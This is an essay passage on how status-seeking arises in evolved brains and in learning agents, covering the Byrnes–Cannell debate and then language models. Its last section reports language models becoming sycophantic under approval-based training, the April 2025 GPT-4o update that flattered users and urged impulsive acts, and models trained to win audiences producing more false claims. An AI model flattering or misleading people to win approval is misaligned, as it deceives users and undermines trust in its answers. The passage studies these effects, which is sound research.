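Economists have explained why evolution might make that substitution anyway. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool for ranking possible actions. In their model, evolution favours a happiness function that measures success against a benchmark and keeps updating the benchmark to match what the person could achieve. Comparisons with one's own past and with peers are both special cases. An earlier draft, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, explains that the benchmark reflects any information that helps assess how well the person is doing.

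A made-up example shows why peers' harvests are informative. Hard work adds 2 sacks to a farmer's harvest, and the weather adds between 0 and 10, the same for everyone in the valley. A farmer gets 9 sacks when she is lazy in a good year and 3 when she works hard in a bad year. Judging by her harvest alone, she would learn to be lazy. If half her neighbours work hard each year, the average harvest is 10 in the good year and 2 in the bad one. Compared with that average, she is one sack behind when she is lazy and one ahead when she works hard, so she learns to work hard.

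Samuelson (2004) presents a related model in *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects*. In it, nature makes people care about what others consume to compensate for their incomplete information about the environment. Nöldeke and Samuelson published a correction to the paper in 2005.

Another argument starts from an economic model, described by Dubey and colleagues, in which people can't tell very similar levels of happiness apart and can only be so happy or unhappy. A scale that covered every possible outcome would then be too coarse for everyday choices. In *The evolution of happiness*, Collins repeats the economist Arthur Robson's comparison to a voltmeter, which has to be set to the right range before use. Collins also describes a version of Rayo and Becker's model in which people work out their social position from their peers' incomes and compare it with their position in the previous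 period. Someone who reached the top and stayed there would get no lasting boost from it, much as fully expected approval adds nothing to self-esteem in Will and colleagues' model.

In these models, selection favours comparison because neighbours' results carry information. But a person with such a reward function would want to be above the neighbours as an end in itself, even if it brought no other benefit. The models also imply that people should compare themselves mainly with others in similar circumstances, since a farmer learns little from harvests in a valley with different weather.

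People might also care about relative wealth without any such reward. *Incorporating Concern for Relative Wealth into Economic Models* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 1995) describes people who get no direct satisfaction from relative standing but care about it because it affects which ordinary goods they get to consume. A devaluation test would separate the two explanations. If standing no longer affected what people could get, people in this model would stop caring about it, while those in Rayo and Becker's would continue to compare themselves with others.

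### Evolving a concern for others' rewards

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, ran a search with several agents at once. In groups of five, agents played *Cleanup* and *Harvest*, the two apple games from the experiments on social influence. Each agent's reward was its points plus the output of a small network:

$$u = \mathbf{v}^{\top} \sigma\left(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\right)$$

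The input $\mathbf{f}$ lists each player's recent points, starting with the agent's own. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Agents learned to play through reinforcement learning, while evolution adjusted $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ in a population of 50.

This network could have expressed a desire to be ahead. If $\mathbf{W}$ gave the agent's own points a positive weight and everyone else's a negative one, the agent would get extra reward only when it was beating the others. What evolved depended on how the search was set up:

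- **Each agent has its own reward network, with random partners.** Selection followed the agent's own points. The group did no better in *Cleanup* than agents without reward networks, who ended up with about zero points, and only moderately better in *Harvest*.
- **Each agent has its own reward network, and cooperators play with cooperators.** Groups scored very well. Matching cooperators without reward networks made no difference.
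- **All five players share a reward network, with random partners.** Selection of reward networks followed the group's total. These groups did as well as the matched cooperators.

Wang and colleagues examined the weights of the best shared networks. In *Cleanup*, they interpret the evolved reward as simple pleasure in other agents' rewards. In *Harvest*, the function was more complicated, with two opposing parts, perhaps to stop agents from taking too many apples. The weights in $\mathbf{W}$ were positive and otherwise arbitrary, so they show no sign of a reward for beating others, as one would expect from a search based on the group's total reward.

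The individually evolved networks would be a better place to look for a concern with rank. Wang and colleagues say such networks tend to evolve selfishly, but report the final weights only for shared ones. In *Harvest*, agents with individual networks fined each other more often than agents with the best shared networks. That could reflect a wish to get ahead, but fining rivals also drives them away from apples, which is useful to an agent whether or not it cares about rank.

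Selection can also favour harming rivals simply because it depends on relative scores. A fine takes 1 point from the agent that imposes it and 50 from its target. In a population of 50, that lowers the average score of the other 49 by 1.02, so the agent barely gains on them. If only the five players in a game competed to be copied, the average score of the other four would fall by 12.5, and fining would give the agent a large advantage. A search with a small population might therefore produce a taste for putting others down where a larger one would not.

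A reward for relative standing also requires a way to measure that standing. Wang and colleagues assumed that every agent knew the others' rewards perfectly, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) notes that the standard social terms in reward functions all require this information. Animals can observe only outward signs, so an evolved drive might depend on signs such as who steps aside for whom, which are much closer to status than to relative wealth.

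### Recent work and a missing experiment

Two more recent studies also involve evolution and social concerns, but neither evolves a reward for rank. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) rewards agents according to the genes they share with others. That reward is hand-written and has yet to be tested in an open-ended world.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, searched over how individuals respond to their neighbours' success, but this response was part of fitness rather than a reward that agents learn from. The fitness of individual $i$ depends on its own payoff plus $\lambda_i$ times its neighbours' average payoff, so an individual with a negative $\lambda_i$ does worse when its neighbours do well. The researchers found that the mix of $\lambda$ values that best promotes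 cooperation varies between individuals but leans positive overall. Because they were searching for cooperation, this result is a poor test of whether selection favours rivalry.

| Work | What counted as success | What was favoured | Could rank have been favoured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Food eaten by one agent | Eating, unfamiliar actions, opening boxes | No, there were no other agents |
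| Dubey and colleagues | Task reward of one agent | Comparison with a set level, sometimes with habituation | No, there were no other agents |
| Rayo and Becker | Evolutionary success, in a mathematical model | Success relative to a benchmark that can include peers | Yes, and in one version it was |
| Wang and colleagues, shared networks | The group's total points | Others' rewards, with a more complex function in *Harvest* | Yes, but the weights give no sign of it |

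None of the simulated searches produced a reward for rank among others. The only positive result comes from economic theory, where relative standing matters because it helps people judge their own actions.

*Chicken Coop* would be a simple place to test this in practice. An outer loop could adjust how much each agent dislikes yielding, starting from zero, and score agents on their game points alone. If the calculation above is right, the dislike should spread to a minority of agents when the search scores individuals, and should not spread when it scores whole groups. Hughes and colleagues set the weights of their agents' reputation penalty in *Cleanup* by hand. A search could also show whether selection would keep those weights or reduce them to zero.

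## The dispute over whether a drive for status has to be built in

People love money, but nobody thinks evolution gave them a reward for banknotes. They learn to want money because it gets them other things. Status also gets people other things, so they might learn to want it in the same way. Alternatively, evolution may have given them a reward for rank, or for something close to it.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks people learn the drive for status. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he argues that most human motives, including the desire for status, grow out of empowerment, a general drive for control over the future. Much of what a person can do depends on other people, so influence over them increases that control. He cites the social influence experiments by Jaques and colleagues in support. But the agents in those experiments were rewarded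 directly for influence, so the experiments can't show that a desire for influence grows out of a more general drive.

Steven Byrnes thinks that general drives aren't enough to produce a drive for status and that the brain must have a built-in social reward. He set out his disagreement with Jacob Cannell in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), which includes Cannell's replies.

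A third view, which Byrnes describes as mainstream in evolutionary psychology, is that people have an innate drive for status itself. Anderson and colleagues' case for a fundamental desire for status is often read this way, but none of their four requirements for a fundamental motive mentions genes or how early in life the motive appears. A desire that everyone learned in childhood and came to hold for its own sake would meet all four. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* lists the desire for status among many high-level motives, including the need to belong and the need for competence. Its subtitle is a call for psychologists to "unpack the black box", and Byrnes would agree, since naming a motive doesn't explain how a brain produces it.

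### Instinct, experience or reasoning

Byrnes suggested three possible explanations for anything that most people do and that increases their empowerment:

1. They have an innate drive to do it, as with breathing.
2. They have done it before and learned that good things follow, as with checking the weather forecast.
3. They have worked out that it pays, or learned this from other people, as with avoiding prison when one has never been there.

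For a learning agent, these correspond roughly to the reward function, learned values and planning. Cannell thinks the drive for status is almost entirely a learned value, acquired through planning. A child's brain works out that a parent's good opinion gives the child more options, and stores the result as a value. After that, the child seeks the good opinion without having to work out why it is useful. Cannell stresses that all this happens unconsciously.

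Byrnes objected that Cannell's theory treats fun and status only as means, while people want them as ends in themselves. But a stored value would probably feel like an end to the person who had it, so introspection can't show which view is right.

Cannell's position was not always clear. When Byrnes first read him, he asked whether Cannell meant that people have an innate desire for empowerment and discover that status serves it, or that they have an innate desire for status, which evolved because status tended to empower their ancestors. Cannell replied "Yeah mostly this", which Byrnes took to mean the second. But in later replies, Cannell wrote that the drive for status is "not truly innate at all" and that children learn it very early.

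### How Byrnes changed his mind

Byrnes has always held that experience and reasoning can't fully explain why people seek status, but he has changed his mind about which reward is innate.

In an early exchange with Cannell, he argued that people want power largely because they want status, not the other way round. In 2022, he still believed strongly in an innate status drive. He then tried to define it in an essay on valence, his word for how good or bad a thought seems to the brain. He proposed that people find it rewarding to believe that others, especially those they respect, have a pleasant reaction when thinking of them.

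Readers pointed out that this didn't quite describe status. Everyone may be glad to think of a humble, helpful student who has no particular status, and a powerful politician has high status even among people who can't stand him. Byrnes also came to think that the account didn't explain competition for status. In June 2024, he marked the essay as out of date and pointed readers to a replacement, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, which proposes an innate "drive to feel liked / admired". He regarded this drive as closely related to the desire for status but distinct from it.

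Byrnes next proposed the brain circuit and Approval Reward described earlier. By 2026, he had rejected the idea that status could be an innate goal, calling it "just too abstract". He now regards status-seeking as one of several results of Approval Reward.

This brings Byrnes closer to Cannell. Both now think that people learn to want status as such, but they still disagree about which reward drives that learning. Cannell proposes one with no social content, while Byrnes proposes one that responds to other people's feelings.

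### Is one general drive simpler?

Cannell's main argument for empowerment is that it can explain why children play, why adults enjoy unfamiliar games and why people quickly learn to value money, as well as why they seek status. A drive for status would explain only the last of these. He also argues that the brainstem has no room for a separate reward for everything people can learn to do.

Byrnes replies that the older parts of the brain look like a collection of special-purpose devices. For example, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by making the animal hungry, rewarding it for getting food, and reducing its fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. He asks Cannell to imagine two learning agents with identical bodies. One gets a general reward for empowerment, and the other also gets rewards for a few useful actions, such as standing up. The second should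 learn faster and more reliably, especially early on, so evolution would probably add such rewards.

Cannell's theory may not be much simpler than one with a built-in drive for approval, because he already accepts innate circuits for sexual attraction, altruism and anger at injustice. When Byrnes estimated that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, Cannell thought that sounded reasonable, and a few more lines for approval would add little to that total. Empowerment is also much easier to define than to compute. Cannell acknowledges that calculating it exactly over long periods is infeasible, so a brain would need approximations, which might themselves be complicated.

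Byrnes's theory also explains compassion, spite and the desire for approval with a single proposed circuit. He has guessed that he expects about 30 innate social reactions and Cannell about five, which is a real difference but one of degree.

### Can a child tell what brings control?

Byrnes's most direct objection is that infants can't calculate which actions will empower them. Even adults often can't. For example, whether carrying lock picks increases a person's options depends on where that person will be later in the day. The picks might help someone who gets locked out in a city, but they are useless weight on a remote mountain, and they could look bad in a police search anywhere.

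An animal with a drive for empowerment will therefore do what it has come to believe empowers it, which may not be what actually does. Byrnes gives the example of newborn bats, which he says flap their wings constantly although they can't yet fly. Flapping would be just as useless to human babies at that age, but they don't practise it.

Cannell answers that estimates of empowerment always depend on what the agent has learned so far. He thinks a newborn's estimates concern things like limbs and sounds, and that bats and babies move differently mainly because their arms differ. As children learn more, they discover that their parents' beliefs and moods determine much of what they are allowed to do. A general drive for control applies equally to the position of an arm and the opinion of a parent, so children try to control both.

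This reply works better for status than for wings. A bat benefits from flying only weeks after it begins to flap, but a child who pleases a parent may get a toy within seconds. The child can learn even if no benefit arrives, as long as the child can sense that a pleased parent leaves more options open.

But wanting to control someone's opinion is different from wanting that opinion to be good, as the example of the contrary follower showed. Cannell could reply that, in practice, parents give more freedom to a child they are pleased with. That would explain why children prefer praise to blame, but it also implies that they should eventually lose interest in praise that doesn't change their options.

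### Differences between people

Byrnes once considered heritability the best place to start on the question of whether a drive for status is built in. He is fairly sure that people differ in how much they care about status, that these differences depend partly on genes, and that family environment and intelligence have little to do with them. If people sought status only because it was useful, he argues, genes shouldn't have much effect on how much they wanted it. He compares status-seeking with using one's fingernails to scratch an itch, a learned strategy that nearly everyone uses. He cites no studies for these claims about status.

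Cannell replies that genes could affect learning without specifying what people learn. They might, for example, set the balance between curiosity and empowerment at different ages. A child with more curiosity would then grow up more interested in the world and less interested in status.

A defender of the learned account can reply even more simply that people with the same reward function can get different results. Suppose two children both try to impress others, and each success is worth 1 point. If one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 20%, the update rule will bring the value of trying to about 0.6 for the first child and 0.2 for the second. If success depends on inherited looks, height or charm, the desire for status will also be partly heritable, even though nothing in the reward function refers to status. Showing that the desire doesn't depend on intelligence would rule out only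 one of the inherited traits that could have this effect.

A reader complained that Byrnes was trying to have it both ways, by treating both the universality of status-seeking and the variation in it as evidence for genes. The reader also claimed to be a counterexample, having never noticed any emotions about status. Byrnes answered that a drive can exist in every culture and still vary in strength within each one, as hunger does. His own children hardly seem to want food when they are hungry, and just get crankier. In the same way, he suggested, everyone's brain may convert evidence of status into reward, but at a different rate:

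$$\text{reward from status} = F \times \text{evidence of status}$$

The reader's $F$ might be close to zero. That resolves the contradiction, but it also makes the theory hard to test, because any level of interest in status will fit some value of $F$. It would help to measure $F$ in a way that didn't rely on how much the person seeks status.

### Universality and early childhood

Like pride, status-seeking could be universal and still be learned. People everywhere grow up depending on others, so they could all reach the same conclusion about status. Byrnes calls this "convergent learning" and criticises evolutionary psychologists for ignoring it. He agrees with them that there is an innate drive, but thinks they were right by luck.

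He puts more weight on the argument that children crave admiration from very early on, including when it makes no obvious difference to their lives. The reader who felt no interest in status replied that children also encounter social cues very early, and that their survival depends on the people who give those cues. Cannell likewise expects the learning to happen early.

Settling this dispute would require a child who had seen approval but never benefited from it. No such child exists, because the people who smile at infants also feed them. Byrnes points to studies showing that baby mice run from an approaching bird the first time they see one, so they can't have learned to do it, but he has no comparable result for approval. He also wrote in 2022 that he knew of no part of the hypothalamus or brainstem whose stimulation makes people feel high in status.

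### What other animals can tell us

Byrnes thinks some other animals may share the desire for admiration, such as the Arabian babbler, a bird that lives in groups and seems to have something like prestige. He also cites rodent studies in which small groups of neurons, mostly in the hypothalamus, control innate social behaviour.

A rank order among animals is poor evidence by itself of a built-in drive for status, because the agents in *Chicken Coop* formed one with no reward for rank. The rodent studies are more useful, since they show that a brain can contain innate social drives. Cannell doesn't deny this, but he thinks such drives matter less in humans. He estimates that a human brain does about 10,000 times as much learning as a cat's by the time it is trained, and argues that larger brains rely more on what they learn.

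Cannell also describes a game between his young dog and cat. At first, each chased the other about equally often. The cat then learned that it nearly always lost and ended up pinned to the floor, so it began to run for safety. He attributes this change to a general dislike of having no options rather than a special drive to avoid being dominated.

Byrnes accepts that no animal wants to be pinned once a fight has started, but he asks why two relaxed animals with nothing to compete for start play-fighting at all. Play probably makes them better fighters as adults, but a young animal can't learn that in advance. Byrnes's objection about why the game started seems strong, but Cannell's explanation of how the cat came to give way seems adequate, and that question is more relevant to rank.

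### People who want power but not approval

Some people seem to be ambitious without wanting approval. Byrnes thinks some high-functioning sociopaths get by socially on learned strategy alone. Martha Stout, whose patients had told her about sociopaths for almost 25 years, says the best sign of a sociopath is an appeal for pity. Pity can get a person favours, but it doesn't raise their standing. Byrnes reasons that most people avoid this strategy because they have an innate desire to be admired, and that sociopaths use it because they lack that desire.

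His evidence is thin, since it comes only from Stout's book and two people he has known. A reader also suggested that sociopaths may have learned different strategies from traumatic childhoods. But the argument still raises a difficulty for Cannell. If the desire for approval came from a general desire for control, people with a strong desire for control should usually have a strong desire for approval too. Sociopaths seem to have a strong desire for control without a strong desire for approval.

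Cannell's theory can allow for this, because an agent that wants only control will use whatever method is easiest. Sometimes that is winning admiration, but it can also be provoking fear or pity. This describes a sociopath fairly well but not most other people, who care how they get their way and what others think of them afterwards.

### Useless admiration and costly principles

Byrnes would be happier to hear that the actor Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than to hear that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. When he made a similar point about Taylor Swift, a reader replied that her attention might well have a lot of benefits. The comparison with the official is meant to rule out such benefits as the explanation.

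Pleasure in useless admiration may not exclude a learned drive. Someone who has often benefited from the good opinion of people they admire could learn a rough rule that such opinions are good to have, and keep applying it where it doesn't hold. Byrnes acknowledges that people may learn a general pattern and miss its exceptions, though he still considers behaviour in such cases strong evidence for an innate drive. Habits pose the same problem for the devaluation test. A single pleasant reaction to useless admiration can't distinguish an innate reward from a learned rule, but a reaction that persists through many such experiences would.

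People also sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to despise them for it. Byrnes uses this to argue against the idea that they are really seeking status. He thinks they are following a sense of right and wrong that other people helped to shape, sometimes very indirectly. On his theory, they may be living up to the standards of an imagined observer.

One possible reply is that they are seeking status unconsciously. In the discussion of Byrnes's 2026 post, a reader suggested that even someone who enjoys disagreeing with people may subconsciously calculate status when choosing what to disagree about. Byrnes doesn't think evolution could have hidden such a motive from the people who have it. He compares this to asking a programmer to make an image classifier confused only about the shape of the tyres on a Toyota Camry, by editing the training code without touching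 the data. The training code contains nothing about tyres, so the programmer has no line to edit. Byrnes argues that genes have just as little access to specific things that people learn about themselves.

The comparison weakens theories that people evolved to deceive themselves about status in particular, though people can still misjudge their motives in ordinary ways. People sometimes keep to principles that put them at a disadvantage. This is good evidence against the claim that people always seek status, but hardly any theory makes that claim. It is less useful for deciding between the other two positions, since people could have learned a principle when it helped them and kept to it after it stopped helping.

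### Pointing a reward at something the brain has yet to learn

Byrnes abandoned the idea of an innate status drive because of the symbol grounding problem, which his brain circuit is meant to solve. An innate drive has to respond to things people learn during their lives, such as an acquaintance's low opinion of them, but genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent that opinion.

To learn the connection, the brain would still need a signal that indicates when the connection is right, and something innate has to supply that signal.

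Imprinting in geese shows how evolution can get round the problem. For a few hours after hatching, about 13 to 16 hours in, a gosling learns to recognise its mother and then follows her around. Byrnes proposes that this works as follows:

1. An innate detector in the gosling's brain responds to anything that looks roughly like a mother. It is so crude that a boot or a box can set it off.
2. Each time it responds, it trains a second, more flexible circuit to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at.
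3. When the critical period ends, the second circuit stops learning.
4. From then on, its output feeds an innate reward for staying near the thing it recognises.

The genes only need to specify a crude detector, rather than a picture of the mother, as long as it usually identifies her at the right time.

Cannell has a very similar idea, which he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. In his example, simple innate detectors for human shapes and symmetry help the brain find its learned concept of an attractive person. He and Byrnes therefore agree on the general solution, but they have yet to settle whether any crude detector could pick out status.

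An innate detector for status looks difficult to build. Researchers think that the innate face detector in humans responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, and that the bird detector in mice responds to a dark blob that grows in the upper part of the visual field. Status has no such simple appearance, because it depends on what several people think of someone compared with what they think of others, and it looks different in a playground than in a parliament. A person's pleasure is much easier to detect, particularly during eye contact, which is why Byrnes builds his theory on detecting pleasure.

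A reader had made much the same objection to Byrnes's earlier proposal of a status drive, arguing that an innate part of the brain cannot reward one particular thought about what other people think. At the time, Byrnes hoped to prove the reader wrong with a detailed model. His 2024 model rewards something broader than status, so the reader was at least partly right.

In a later online discussion, one participant pointed out that people seek prestige on internet forums where they never see anybody's face. The participant concluded that status-seeking must have spread well beyond any crude signal that started it, and took this as a sign that evolution had somehow attached a motive to the concept of status. Another participant asked how anyone could know that a single concept was involved. A boy might want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of film stardom at dinner without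 any idea of status connecting the two. A reward for being liked, combined with ordinary learning, could produce both desires.

Cannell acknowledges that the grounding problem also affects his theory. If empowerment measures control over what an agent observes, the agent can easily get a lot of it from a mirror or an echo. He therefore prefers to measure control over the state of the world, but an agent has access to that state only through its own learned model. A brain that rewarded control over other people's opinions would need some way of finding those opinions in its model. Rewarding empowerment avoids that requirement, but the brain would still need to pick out what matters from a great deal that doesn't.

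### What carries over to artificial agents

Most of the evidence about genes, cultures and animal brains concerns the reward function that evolved in people. It has little bearing on an artificial agent, whose reward function comes from a programmer. Even if twin studies proved that the human desire for status was innate, agents without such a drive could still learn to seek status.

Cannell and Byrnes both give reasons to expect that artificial agents would learn to seek status without a built-in drive for it. Byrnes writes that someone who thought clearly and wanted only to empower herself would try to win friends and high status, and that people learn such behaviour because it is useful for so many goals. An artificial agent that depended on other agents should be able to learn the same thing without a social reward. Cannell and Byrnes disagree about whether such an agent would care about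 others' opinions when those opinions made no difference to its other goals.

The objection about infants also applies to artificial agents, since an untrained agent with a reward for empowerment can't know that status is useful either. The argument that extra rewards speed up learning applies too, and it gives programmers a practical reason to add them. Cannell and Byrnes also agree that a programmer could build a capable agent without the circuits behind human empathy and anger. Such an agent might seek status by whatever method worked, much as Byrnes thinks a sociopath does.

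The grounding problem applies only partly to artificial agents. In *Chicken Coop*, a programmer could read each agent's rank from the record of the game and reward the agent for it directly. This would be harder with an agent that learned its own concepts from raw experience, because the programmer would have to find where those concepts were. Cannell suggests using interpretability tools, which examine the inside of a trained network, to find the network's model of other agents and build that model into the next network's reward. Evolution couldn't inspect a finished brain this way, so a programmer may be able to specify status even if it is too abstract for genes to specify.

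### Where the theories make different predictions

All three theories predict that people will seek status when it is useful. To tell the theories apart, an experimenter would have to change what status brings or what other people have. The experiment could use three agents that have already learned to seek admiration and that keep learning throughout. One is rewarded for empowerment, one for approval from those it admires, and one for ranking above others.

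| Change | Reward for empowerment | Reward for approval | Reward for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees that others admire it, but can neither influence their opinion nor gain anything from it | Interest fades | Still satisfied | Still satisfied, if admiration puts it ahead |
| Everyone else becomes just as admired, and the agent keeps all its options | No change | No change | Less satisfied |

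The first change, like having others step aside at fixed times, removes the control that admiration brings, so it distinguishes Cannell's view from Byrnes's. The second distinguishes Byrnes's view from the view that a drive for status itself is innate, because approval, unlike high rank, can go to everyone at once.

With people, the first test would be slow and hard to interpret, because nobody knows how quickly a lesson from childhood fades, and it might outlast the experiment. Praise also loses much of its effect once people expect it, as Will and colleagues found with self-esteem. A fair comparison would therefore need two kinds of praise that were equally surprising and came from equally admired people, but only one of which brought any further benefit. People who had only learned to value praise should gradually care less about the useless kind, while an innate reward for approval should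 preserve much more of its appeal.

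## Status-seeking and pride in language models

Before a language model takes on any task, its developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people who boast, flatter, defer to superiors and compete for rank. The agents in *Chicken Coop* and *Cleanup* had no such material to draw on, so their social behaviour had to come from their rewards and from each other. In a language model, the same behaviour can have three quite different sources:

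- **Imitation.** The model has learned to continue text as people would, and people in texts care about status.
- **Training on approval.** Developers have adjusted the model towards responses that people rate highly.
- **The situation.** The model's instructions mention rank, or there is a scoreboard in front of it, so that seeking votes is part of the task or helps with it.

Suppose a model finishes some code and writes that it is proud of the result. It may be imitating people, who often write this after good work. It may also have been trained on ratings from people who preferred a warm tone, or been instructed to play an enthusiastic colleague. The words would be the same in each case, so they can't show that the model has a motive.

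To separate the sources, an experimenter has to change one and keep the others fixed. Comparing a finished model with its base model, which has learned only to predict text, tests the effect of later training. Hiding the scoreboard tests the effect of the situation. Imitation is the hardest to remove, because someone would have to train a new model on text with no trace of status in it.

### Why ratings favour seeming good

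OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a base model into a finished one. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that score whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

People can't score every response, so developers commonly train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. Raters compare two responses and pick one. The reward model gives each response a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores so that

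$$P(\text{rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

fits the raters' choices as closely as possible. Bonabeau and colleagues used the same formula for the chance that one animal beats another, with force in place of the score. If raters pick A 73% of the time, A's score ends up about 1 point above B's.

Raters can reward only what they notice. Say, for illustration, that an honest answer wins approval 60% of the time. A flattering answer with a mistake in it wins approval 80% of the time if the rater misses the mistake, and 20% if the rater spots it. If raters spot a fraction $d$ of such mistakes, the flattering answer wins approval with probability

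$$0.8(1 - d) + 0.2d = 0.8 - 0.6d$$

It therefore beats the honest answer when raters spot fewer than a third of the mistakes. Training would then push the model towards sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy), even though no rater wanted this.

A reward model is much like the internal model in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent, but the agent kept its model after the caregiver left, whereas developers normally use a reward model only during training. The finished language model receives no reward when someone chats with it, and a thumbs-up affects its later behaviour only if the developer trains on it.

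A sycophantic model may therefore have just a habit of agreeing. To test this, users could mention that they admire people who contradict them. A model with only the habit would keep agreeing, while one that sought approval would start to disagree. Even then, it might be disagreeing only because it took the remark as an instruction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem on a large scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began to restore the previous version on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Willison (2025) quotes the post's admission that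 OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI had in effect rewarded the model for pleasing users, and user approval also influenced the decision to release it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good and a small group of users seemed to like it. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

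Both versions were GPT-4o, so imitation of human text is unlikely to explain the difference between them. Training on approval is the most plausible cause, but the evidence isn't experimental. The update also included changes related to memory and newer data, and OpenAI doesn't report training a version with every change except the new reward signal, which would have been the obvious control. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

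Flattery also differs from status-seeking. A thumbs-up records whether one user liked one answer, not how the model ranks among others. If ratings did cause the change, the model learned to win approval from whoever it was talking to, which is closer to Byrnes's Approval Reward than to a drive for rank.

### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, provide a cleaner before-and-after comparison. They took two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained them to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. The training worked like this:

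1. The model wrote two competing messages about the same product, candidate or story.
2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each gave their thoughts and chose a message.
3. The researchers trained the model to produce the winning message and the reasoning that had led to it. In a version called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts.

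They then tested the models on new material and had GPT-4o check the messages for false claims and other problems. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the original.

| Model and task | Contests won against the original model | Messages with false claims, before training | Messages with false claims, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
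| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases. The largest, 189% for false claims in Qwen's social media posts, amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's social media posts, by contrast, became both more popular and more accurate. False claims also didn't always help a model win. In the version without text feedback, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but the trained model won only 50.1% of contests.

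Some of the gain in popularity carried over to real people. They chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

Each model served as its own control, so the extra training must have caused the changes, whatever the model had already learned from human text. It is less clear how much of the change came from the audience's preferences, because training a model on its own messages might change its later messages somewhat no matter which ones the researchers picked. Training on randomly chosen messages could serve as a further control.

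The trained models had learned to write messages that win. They could do this without wanting to be popular, and they received no reward for winning the final contests. They resemble an agent that flashes its light in the orchard because flashing was rewarded in the past.

### Telling a model that it is senior

Other experiments introduce status directly. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a Columbia University master's thesis, adapted a 1972 psychology experiment in which pairs of enlisted airmen made difficult visual judgements together. Each believed that the other held a different rank, and the experiment measured how often they deferred to a supposed officer.

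In Barkett's version, two models separately rated the same film review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Each model was told the other's role, saw both ratings and could change its own. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. Each row of the table covers about 500 trials.

| Models | Roles | First model defers | Second model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
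| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Senior and junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior and junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior and senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |

For the two identical models, the equal condition is a good control, and it shows the roles made a large difference. But the prompts also stated whose judgement should take precedence. In a pilot that gave only credentials and expertise, the gap between the models was 6 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. Barkett concludes that the models respond mainly to explicit instructions about authority and much less to indirect signs of status.

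The most likely source is therefore the situation combined with training to follow instructions. Barkett did not test a base model, so imitation may also contribute. Barkett points out that the models had almost certainly seen writing about the 1972 experiment itself.

Barkett also argues that weaker models defer to stronger ones, but the table gives little support for this. When the roles were equal, GPT-4.1-nano deferred to the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo nearly as often as the reverse. The scoring may explain why both rates were so high. A model can move towards its partner only if their first ratings differ, and two different models probably disagree more often than two copies of one model.

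The thesis warns that status-seeking could make AI systems deceptive, but no model in the experiment had a chance to seek status, because the experimenter assigned the roles and the models could only decide how much to defer. To test for status-seeking, an experimenter could let two models compete for the senior role and vary whether it brings any advantage. If they competed just as hard when the role brought no advantage, even without instructions to win, that would be much better evidence of status-seeking.

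### Karma on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, gives models more opportunity to gain standing. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. An upvote adds one point to an agent's "karma" and a downvote takes one away (*How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, 2026). The home page includes a leaderboard that uses karma (*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, 2026).

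An upvote doesn't itself adjust the network behind an agent, so karma is not a reward in the reinforcement learning sense. An agent can respond to its popularity only if it reads about it in text. Many Moltbook agents run on a program called OpenClaw, which starts each session by loading the agent's log from that day and the day before.

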